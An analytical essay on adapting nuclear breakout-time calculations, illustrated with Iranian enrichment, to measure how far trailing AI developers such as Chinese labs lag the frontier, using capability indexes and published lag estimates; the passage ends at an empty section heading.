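# Can breakout time be applied to AI developers that trail the frontier?

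## How nuclear breakout time is calculated

Nuclear breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon after deciding to do so. Governments and think tanks have used the figure for years, above all for Iran, because making the material is slow, industrial work that outsiders have some chance of seeing. The figure excludes the time needed to build and deliver the weapon, and the true time would be shorter than the estimate if the state had a secret parallel plant.

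Some writers on AI policy want a similar figure for how long a trailing AI developer would need to reach a dangerous level of capability, or to catch up with the leader. A state that breaks out needs a fixed quantity of uranium, but a trailing AI developer is chasing a level of capability that keeps rising, and that may rise faster as AI systems take over more of the research. How much of the concept applies to AI depends on what the nuclear estimate includes.

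### The target

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, anything at 20% or above counts as highly enriched, and weapons designers usually want about 90%. A state can also make a bomb from plutonium, but the Iranian estimates concern uranium.

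The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, sets the amount that counts as "enough". Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, that amount is 25 kg of contained U-235. It includes an allowance for losses in conversion and manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes a common gloss by Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who describes a significant quantity as roughly the material for one bomb of the Nagasaki type.

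### Separative work

Modern plants enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. The operator turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a fast-spinning cylinder, where the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. One machine separates the isotopes only a little, so operators connect many machines in a cascade. Each stage passes a slightly richer stream to the next stage and a slightly poorer one back.

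Three streams matter for the calculation. The plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns out a mass P of product and a mass T of depleted waste, known as tails. Write f, p and t for the share of U-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so F = P + T, and no U-235 disappears either, so fF = pP + tT. Together these give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F / P = (p − t) / (f − t)

The effort involved is separative work, which engineers count in separative work units (SWU). Energy Education's *Separative work unit* gives the value function from which it follows:

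V(x) = (1 − 2x) · ln((1 − x) / x)

Separative work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture approaches purity in either isotope. Separative work is the total value of the two streams that leave the plant, minus the value of the stream that enters. It does not measure energy, so two machines can do the same separative work while using very different amounts of electricity.

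For example, a plant might enrich natural uranium from 0.711% to 90% U-235, leaving 0.3% in the tails, to make one significant quantity. The product has to contain 25 kg of U-235, so its mass is 25 / 0.9, or 27.8 kg. The feed ratio is (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), about 218, so the plant needs about 6,060 kg of natural uranium. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by the corresponding mass, then subtracting the feed term from the sum of the other two, gives 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU.

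A plant with 5,000 centrifuges, each doing one SWU a year, would finish that job in 1.07 years, so its breakout time is just under 13 months.

The operator can choose how much U-235 to leave in the waste, or tails. Leaving only 0.2% cuts the feed to about 4,900 kg but raises the work to about 6,300 SWU, so a state in a hurry with plenty of raw uranium would prefer to leave more U-235 in the waste. The 25 kg figure is more disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the IAEA's quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are indefensible and should fall by a factor of about eight. With that reduction, the plant above would need about seven weeks. The change would matter a good deal to anyone planning inspections,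 but it wouldn't affect the method, because work is proportional to product and every estimate would shrink by the same factor.

### Why the last stretch is short

If the same plant starts with uranium already enriched to 60%, it needs only 42 kg of feed and 126 SWU to produce one significant quantity at 90%, which takes about nine days. (If the operator leaves the tails at 20%, the work falls to 62 SWU but the feed rises to 49 kg.) The table repeats the calculation for two starting enrichment levels in between, with tails at 0.3% throughout.

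| Starting stock | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Share of the job already done | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 6,062 kg | 5,360 SWU | none | 13 months |
| 3.67% | 739 kg | 1,917 SWU | 64% | 4.6 months |
| 20% | 126 kg | 513 SWU | 90% | 37 days |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 98% | 9 days |

Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%, so the percentage understates how much of the work is done. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. At 20% enrichment the ratio is four to one, and at 90% there is one atom of U-238 for every nine of U-235. Enrichment to 20% therefore removes most of the U-238, which leaves the centrifuges far less gas to process.

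Enrichment therefore speeds up near the end. The plant in the example takes more than eleven months to reach 20% and five weeks to do the rest. Its centrifuges deliver a constant 5,000 SWU a year, so the speedup comes entirely from the shrinking mass of material. Anyone with the formula can calculate the size of the speedup in advance, and it stops at a known point.

### The one-year target in the 2015 Iran deal

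In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. Before the deal, American officials had estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months, and the negotiators wanted to extend it to at least a year.

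Each of the deal's main limits affects a term in the calculation. The deal left Iran about 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for enrichment, which fixed the plant's capacity. It also capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched material at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which fixed the head start. That stock contains about 203 kg of uranium and represents about 940 SWU of work already done, leaving about 4,420 SWU. Assuming each centrifuge produces roughly 0.9 SWU a year, the remaining work would take a little under twelve months. At 0.75 SWU it would take fourteen months, but the limits are still clearly consistent with the target.

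The negotiators chose the year by considering how long the rest of the world would need to notice a breakout and respond, rather than by solving an equation. Inspectors have to find a discrepancy and rule out an innocent explanation. Governments then have to agree on what they have seen, try diplomacy or sanctions, and prepare force if those fail. If the breakout time is longer than these steps combined, a state has little reason to try, because others can stop it before it has the material. If it is shorter, nobody can act in time, even if inspectors report the breakout.

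The IAEA uses similar reasoning to plan its inspections. It estimates a material's conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if the necessary facilities already existed and the other components were ready. The estimate is seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure uranium compounds, and three to twelve months for uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235. The shorter the conversion time, the sooner inspectors must be able to detect that material is missing.

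The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond the limits. By September 2023, Iran's breakout time had fallen to an estimated 12 days, even though Iran had slowed its production of highly enriched uranium and diluted some of its stock. *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reported the estimate, which came from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank that worked from the IAEA's inspection reports. The Institute could be that precise because inspectors were still measuring what Iran had.

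### After inspectors lost sight of the stock

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran stopped admitting inspectors to the damaged sites. *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) reports the Institute's count that the strikes destroyed nearly 22,000 centrifuges, and its assessment that they left no identifiable way to produce weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

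For the first time in over 15 years, the Institute for Science and International Security left out a breakout estimate in its next assessment after the damage, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). In a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, the Institute explained that an estimate would require "unsubstantiated speculation" about which centrifuges existed and worked. Governments did estimate the setback, but their figures disagreed. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, a July 2025 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found that American and Israeli assessments ranged from months to years, and attributed the gap partly to differences in doctrine and tolerance for risk.

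The arithmetic shows why the Institute was right to stop. Suppose Iran can reach enough of its 60% uranium for one bomb, and 126 SWU of enrichment work remain. A surviving or hidden plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would take nine days. A 500 SWU plant would take three months, and a 100 SWU workshop would take fifteen months. With no working centrifuges, Iran could not finish the enrichment at all. The physics is as exact as before, but the result depends on Iran's remaining enrichment capacity, which nobody outside Iran knows.

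A second war, which began in late February 2026, has kept inspectors out. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not verify the location or state of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, and that the whereabouts of a further 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material were unknown. Before June 2025 its inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The highly enriched stock would be enough for about ten bombs at 42 kg each. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June that most people believed this stock was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the strikes. The IAEA has not verified that belief, and it now declines to conclude that Iran has diverted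 no material.

Iran's enrichment capacity is as uncertain as its stock of nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the agency inspect. However, Grossi has said that he sees no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, an Arabic-language report from the following week.

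Estimates are still published, but they now measure something different. Particle.news' *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged*, a brief news summary from May 2026, gives the American figure as nine to twelve months. In August, experts said in ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026), an Israeli report in Hebrew, that Iran could produce a bomb in less than a year. The American figure covers a usable device as well as the material for it, while the 12-day figure from 2023 covered only the material, so the bombing does not explain the whole difference.

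### What makes the figure computable

Four conditions have to hold before anyone can calculate a breakout time.

- The target is fixed. The IAEA's first safeguards glossary put the significant quantity at 25 kg of U-235 in 1980, and the number is the same today, whatever other states have built since.
- Inspectors can count the inputs, which are the stock of uranium at each level of enrichment and the centrifuges that work.
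- The conversion rate is known. Feed and separative work turn into product according to a formula, and engineers know roughly what each type of centrifuge can do in a year.
- The output does not speed its own production. Uranium at 60% leaves less work to do because it is better feed, but it cannot make a centrifuge spin faster or build another one.

In Iran's case, the breakout estimate became unreliable within three months even though only the inspection of inputs had failed. The target, the formula and the inertness of the uranium had not changed. Any counterpart for AI will need all four, or substitutes for those it lacks.

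### The terms for AI

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, often many billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models' answers. Some other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

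Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. It depends on how many specialised chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run.

The frontier is the highest capability that any AI developer has reached at a given date. The leader is the developer or country at the frontier, and a follower is one whose best model is below it. A follower can train on its own chips with its own methods, but it can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires many of the leader's outputs, which the follower can often buy, but not the leader's weights.

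## Ways to measure how far behind a follower is

Press reports usually give a follower's distance from the frontier as a length of time, such as seven months. That figure normally means that the follower is now where the leader was seven months ago. To convert this lag into a breakout time, which describes the future, an analyst has to estimate how fast the follower is improving. If the follower is trying to catch up with a leader that is still working, the analyst also has to estimate how fast the leader is improving.

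### Lag, time to a set level and time to parity

Suppose a single scale gives each developer's best model a score, and both developers gain points at a steady rate. The leader's score today is *L* and the follower's is *F*, so the capability gap is *G* = *L* − *F*. The leader gains *a* points per year and the follower gains *b*.

Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The leader took G / a years to climb from F to L, so:

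Calendar lag = G / a

This formula for calendar lag does not include the follower's speed, so a developer that has just closed its laboratories can have the same lag as one that has just doubled its staff.

Time to a set level is how long the follower needs to reach a named score C, which stays where it is:

Time to a set level = (C − F) / b

The time a follower needs to reach a set score, C, is the nearest equivalent to nuclear breakout time because the target does not move. If C is the leader's score today, that time is G / b, where G is the current gap between the two developers' scores and b is the follower's rate of improvement. This is also how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped improving.

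Time to parity is how long the follower needs to draw level with a leader that keeps advancing. The gap shrinks by b − a points a year, so:

Time to parity = G / (b − a), provided b is greater than a

If b is no greater than a, the follower never catches up. The table uses a gap of 10 points and a leader that gains 15 points a year.

| Follower's gain per year | Calendar lag | Time to the leader's present score | Time to parity |
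|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 8 months | 8.6 months | never |
| 15 points | 8 months | 8 months | never |
| 16 points | 8 months | 7.5 months | 10 years |
| 20 points | 8 months | 6 months | 2 years |

Today it would be hard to tell a follower that gains 14 points a year from one that gains 16. Both are eight months behind the leader and will reach its present score in roughly eight months. But the faster one catches up with the leader in ten years, while the slower one never does and is 20 points behind by then.

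Time to parity is also very sensitive to error, because it divides the gap by a small difference between two estimated rates of progress. The follower that gains 16 points a year needs twenty years to catch up if the leader's true rate is 15.5, but less than seven if it is 14.5. All these formulas assume steady progress, and that assumption fails if AI speeds up the leader's own research.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

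The formulas need a scale on which a point means roughly the same at the top as at the bottom. A single benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) does not provide one, because weak models all score near zero if it is hard and strong models all score near 100% if it is easy.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the ability of the person and the difficulty of the question. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how the index adapts this to AI. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope s, which is how sharply scores rise around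 that point. The expected score is then:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88% and one at 170 should score 98%. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best predict the scores it has collected. This works even if a model has no score on some benchmarks, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark should count.

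Anthropic uses the same method for its own index, which scaling01 uses for a quick check. The index's capability estimate for Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, implies a score slightly below 50% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. The model scored 50.4%.

The fit determines only how far apart the models are, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year. One point therefore corresponds to about 26 days of frontier progress, which makes it easy to convert a gap in points into a lag in time.

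The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Epoch scored DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, at 144.6 in December 2025 and at 146.5 in May 2026, although DeepSeek had not changed it. The difference came from new data and a new fit, and it equals seven weeks of frontier progress. Gaps between models are more stable than the scores, because much of the error shifts every model's score in the same direction. In the May table, the 90% interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was ten points wide, while the interval for the average gap between two groups of models was four points wide.

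### Kimi K3 and Claude Mythos Preview

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The results revived the argument over whether China had caught up.

The analysis by scaling01 compares K3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Epoch had not published an ECI score for either model, so both scores here are estimates. K3's score is 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2), based on the early results that Epoch and Moonshot had released. Mythos Preview's score is 161 (interval 158 to 166), converted from Anthropic's index. The capability gap is about 5.5 points.

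scaling01 estimates the calendar lag from the American models just below and just above K3. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, is slightly weaker than K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, is stronger. K3 arrived 5.3 months after the first and 4.4 months after the second, so the lag is between those figures. The formula gives a lag within that range, since 5.5 points at 14 points a year is 4.7 months. Comparing fitted trend lines, which smooths out individual releases, gives 6.1 months.

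The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the spacing of the releases. K3's own interval is more than four points wide, which equals nearly four months of frontier progress, so the true uncertainty is much larger.

Mythos Preview's score does not affect this lag. If it had scored 200, K3 would still be 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, because the American frontier would have passed K3's level on the same dates. A calendar lag does not measure how far the leader has advanced since passing the follower's level.

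The time to a set level does depend on Mythos Preview. The fitted line for the best Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out. scaling01 calls those 11 months the forward-looking gap, but more than three of them had already passed when Moonshot announced K3. The wait from K3's announcement is 7.7 months, with a 90% range from 5.4 to 11.1. This is the figure to compare with a breakout time, which runs from the present. The 11 months are better read as a forecast of calendar lag, the time between the first American model reaching 161 and the first Chinese model doing so.

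Even the 7.7-month figure depends on which trend is used. Moonshot has gained 13.8 points a year, and its own trend line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, ten weeks before the national trend line does. Its Chinese rival Z.ai has gained 16.2 points a year, and its line reaches 161 on 31 December. These ranges also leave out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score. If its true score is 166, the top of its interval, a follower gaining 14 points a year needs four more months to match it.

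Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has made a similar forecast, though he has an obvious interest in doing so. According to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), he said in June that Z.ai could match Anthropic's Fable before the first quarter of 2027. Fable 5 has an ECI of about 160, so his forecast is close to what Z.ai's past progress implies.

The national trend lines never cross, so they give no time to parity. The result looks less certain for individual companies. OpenAI has gained 14.3 points a year, less than Z.ai, and at those rates Z.ai would close a five-point gap with OpenAI in a little over two and a half years. Anthropic has gained 25 points a year, and at that rate neither Chinese company would ever catch it. But excluding a single model, Mythos Preview, lowers Anthropic's rate by about seven points a year, to 18.1. In the earlier example,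 a difference of only two points determined whether the follower would reach parity in ten years or never.

The choice of index matters even more. The model-testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that averages benchmarks using hand-chosen weights, with 58% of the weight on agent tasks and short coding problems. Using that index, scaling01 finds that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, and that Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February.

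Later results cast doubt on that projection. By late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had since changed its method in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models, so the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Still, an 18-point gap makes a crossing three months later seem unlikely.

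### Published lags

Most other published figures are also calendar lags. Epoch AI compares Chinese models with American ones on ECI, and separately compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. The two comparisons overlap heavily, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of ECI made for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

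The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, have also tested cyber skills. The Decoder covers AISI's results in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* and Lyptus's in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's latest model in May 2026, and an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* covers the result. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has compared public with private tests, as described in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* includes an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the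 Firefox browser.

| Measured by | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, ECI, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 5.7 |
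| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open-weight and closed models, cyber, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek and American models, May 2026 | about 8 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight and American models, September 2026 | about 4 |

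The figures range from four to ten months, apart from Epoch's historical maximum of 14 months, set in May 2024 when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4's level. Some Chinese accounts describe a much larger change in the gap. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026) that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. No gap in Epoch's series, which starts in 2023, is close to two years, and only the lower figures for 2026 are close to three months.

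Tom's Hardware also gives a projection that the lag may grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to American chips and the outputs of American models. Nobody has measured a lag that long on ECI in 2026.

### Why the lags disagree

Some of the spread comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. In its open-weight comparison, Epoch AI resamples its benchmark data many times and recalculates every score. It finds a four-month lag when it counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of those samples. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher, the lag is six months. The stricter rule agrees better with the average gap over the same period, which was 8 points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year. In its earlier comparison, Epoch AI treated two models as equal if they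 were within one point of each other.

The choice of tasks makes a larger difference to the measured lag. K3 matched the best American models at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, so its lag there was zero. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, so its lag there was more than seven months.

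AISI found a similar split within cyber. On 70 separate tasks, such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran models through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 only did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. A low score also doesn't show whether a model lacks hacking skill or can't keep to a long plan. GLM-5.2 seems weaker on long tasks outside cyber as well. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026), a Brazilian report, lists scores of 81 for GLM-5.2 and 85 for Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of work in a computer terminal, but 13 and 26 on long programming tasks.

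Lyptus Research measured the length of tasks that models can handle by how long a human expert would need to do them. The best closed models could handle tasks of about three hours at a 50% success rate, and that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models also trail by about 5.7 months, or one doubling, so they should manage tasks of about an hour and a half. Because task length grows by doubling, the formulas need the gap in doublings rather than in hours.

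Developers can also tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, by training it on similar questions. Tveit Ihle found that the American lead almost doubled when he moved from public tests to private ones, and he suggests that Chinese labs may "teach to the test" without meaning to. Epoch AI likewise warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which would make its own estimate of the lag too short.

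CAISI estimated an eight-month lag using tests that outsiders cannot see. Secrecy keeps developers from tuning their models to the questions, but it also means nobody else can check the result. One commenter in the online discussion noted that a less charitable reader could see an American agency finding American models ahead on tests only it can run, and would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluation had found the opposite. Tveit Ihle's private results fit with CAISI's estimate, which makes bias less likely because he works for neither government, although his analysis predates GLM-5.2.

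Lags also depend on the day of measurement, because developers release models in steps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. The American frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at about 153.5, so the lag on release day was five months. If no better Chinese model had appeared by 28 May, the lag would have grown to 6.3 months, although nobody's research had slowed down. The next release would cut it again. An average over many days, such as Epoch's, smooths out these changes. A figure calculated on the day a follower releases its best model, such as the one for K3, measures the lag at its lowest.

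### Models that developers have not released

All these comparisons date a model from its release. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models internal for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. To account for this, it adds two months to a lag of about seven.

The two months are a personal estimate, but Anthropic's employees did have access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. scaling01 notes that this version may not have been the finished model, and uses the launch date. At 14 points a year, a two-month delay would put the real frontier about 2.3 points above the best released model. That would raise K3's calendar lag from about five months to seven and lengthen the time K3's developer needs to reach the real frontier.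 It would not change the time needed to reach 161, because that level doesn't depend on whether Anthropic has a better unreleased model.

A growing release delay makes the leader seem to slow down even while its internal models keep improving, whereas a constant delay doesn't affect its measured speed. In July, scaling01 suspected that a growing delay explained part of China's apparent catch-up, because American companies were unsure whether they could legally release their most capable models. If so, a projected crossing of the trends could simply result from a change in release policy. A follower could also conceal its progress by holding back its best model, which would make every lag in the table too long.

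### Gaps given as percentages

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of Bloomberg, measures how far Chinese models trail US models as a percentage. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10 to 15% over the preceding year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reported in October that it had reached about 3%, the lowest on record, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model. According to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% as of March, when Bloomberg's figure was several times larger. The two percentages use different scales, so one can't be used to confirm the other.

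A percentage gap between scores can't be converted into months unless the scale has a meaningful zero. K3's ECI of 155.5 is 3.4% below Mythos Preview's 161, but that percentage depends on the scores Epoch chose for its two anchor models. Epoch chose 130 and 150, and could equally have chosen 30 and 50. K3 would then score 55.5 and Mythos Preview 61, a gap of 9%, though the models and the five-month lag would be the same.

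Ordinary test scores have a real zero, but they also have a ceiling, so the gap between two models' scores can shrink even when the follower isn't catching up. On the example benchmark with a difficulty of 150, models with capabilities of 150 and 160 score 50% and 88%. After both gain 20 points of capability, they score 98.2% and 99.8%, but the follower is still ten capability points behind and has made up no time.

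This compression probably does not account for all of China's apparent progress. When scaling01 corrected the Artificial Analysis scores for it, Moonshot and Z.ai had still improved faster at their peak than the American companies. Possible reasons include distillation, tuning to well-known tests and the analysis's selection of the two fastest Chinese labs. Even so, a shrinking percentage gap is weak evidence about how many months behind a developer is. Hindustan Times reports that in June GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, while Fable 5 scored about 17% higher. A 3% gap on another scale could mean a lag of more than four months.

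### Whether one scale can rank both countries

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, questions the idea of a lead in months in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*. He defines an American lead as the set of tasks that a skilled user can do with an American product but not with a Chinese one. By this definition, which country is ahead depends on the user, because China has its own lead in tasks that need a strong model users can run on their own machines without the developer's permission.

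Events in June 2026 illustrate his point. The American government banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. GLM-5.2 appeared the next day, with weights that anyone could download. While the ban lasted, a company in Europe could do more with GLM-5.2 than with Fable 5, regardless of the two models' scores.

ECI assumes that one number per model predicts its scores across many different tests, which could be wrong. If Chinese and American models had entirely separate strengths, indexes built from different tests would rank them differently, but scaling01 finds that ECI and the Artificial Analysis index are strongly correlated. The match is imperfect for K3, which has an ECI of 155.5 when estimated directly but 158.3 when predicted from the usual relation between the two indexes. K3 is somewhat better at coding and agent tasks than its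 general level would suggest. The 2.8-point difference is equivalent to between two and three months of frontier progress, which roughly indicates how far specialisation can distort an overall lag.

ECI doesn't resolve the part of Webster's objection about access, because it measures what a model can do, not who can use it. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the estimate. A customer choosing a product should care about price and permission. Someone estimating how soon a follower could carry out a serious cyberattack needs a lag measured on cyber tasks, such as AISI's. That lag may apply to more than one follower, because once Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, anyone with enough chips to run it was as close to the frontier in cyber as Z.ai.

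## Which AI thresholds stay fixed

Estimating how long a follower will take to reach a fixed level is useful only if reaching that level changes something. Getting a first nuclear weapon does, because a state that can deliver one bomb can threaten a rival's capital. That threat is nearly as serious for a rival with thousands of bombs as for one with ten. The bomb therefore has absolute value, meaning that its effect barely depends on how many the rival owns. A capability has relative value if its effect depends on what others have, so the level a follower needs rises as others advance.

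### The bomb, the arsenal and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. American planners then had to consider that their country could lose cities in a future war, even though it had roughly 200 bombs and the Soviet Union had hardly any.

A breakout calculation for one bomb could not have predicted when the Soviet Union would match the American arsenal, because that depended on how many more weapons the United States chose to build. Historians estimate that by 1955 the Soviet Union had about 200 weapons, roughly what the United States had in 1949, while the United States had more than 2,000. The Soviet Union was about six years behind, and the gap in weapons had grown about tenfold.

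The Soviet Union met the goal of having a bomb in 1949, but the hydrogen bomb put it behind again on the goal of having one as good as the Americans'. In November 1952 the United States tested a fusion device nearly 500 times as powerful as the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full two-stage one in November 1955, three years after the American test.

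The first bomb's value was absolute because nobody could reliably stop one. An effective defense would have made it relative, since the value of a small arsenal would then have depended on how many bombs could get through. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute discusses how advanced AI might have a similar effect, by making missile submarines and mobile launchers visible enough to destroy before they fire. According to the article, AI will probably help with hiding as well as finding, so the outcome is uncertain, but a threshold that has stayed fixed for eighty years could start to move.

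### Which AI capabilities pass the test

The ability to help someone make a biological weapon is the AI threshold most like the first bomb in nuclear breakout time. A pathogen infects people the same way no matter which developer leads, so a model that helps someone make one is about as dangerous if it comes from a trailing developer as if it comes from the leader.

The capability level needed to automate AI engineering is fixed, because a model that can do an engineer's work gives its owner the same extra labour whether or not the leader has a better model. But whether that labour helps a follower narrow the gap depends on how much of it the leader has.

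Cyber offence is relative to the defences it meets. Suppose those defences stand at *D* on the same scale as the follower's score *F*, and gain *d* points a year while the follower gains *b*. The wait until the follower can beat them is:

Time to beat the defences = (D − F) / (b − d), provided b is greater than d

If the follower is 10 points short and gains 14 points a year, it closes the gap in 8.6 months if defences don't improve, and in two and a half years if they gain 10 points a year. If defences also gain 14 points a year, it never closes the gap. The formula has the same form as the one for time to parity, with defenders in place of the leader. Nobody has measured *d*, the rate at which defences improve.

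Market share is more clearly relative, because customers compare a product with whatever else is on sale. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that publishes on AI risk, reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, although the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. Some of that gap exists because the Chinese companies give models away, but a developer that matches last year's leader clearly doesn't earn what that leader did.

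### Decisive strategic advantage

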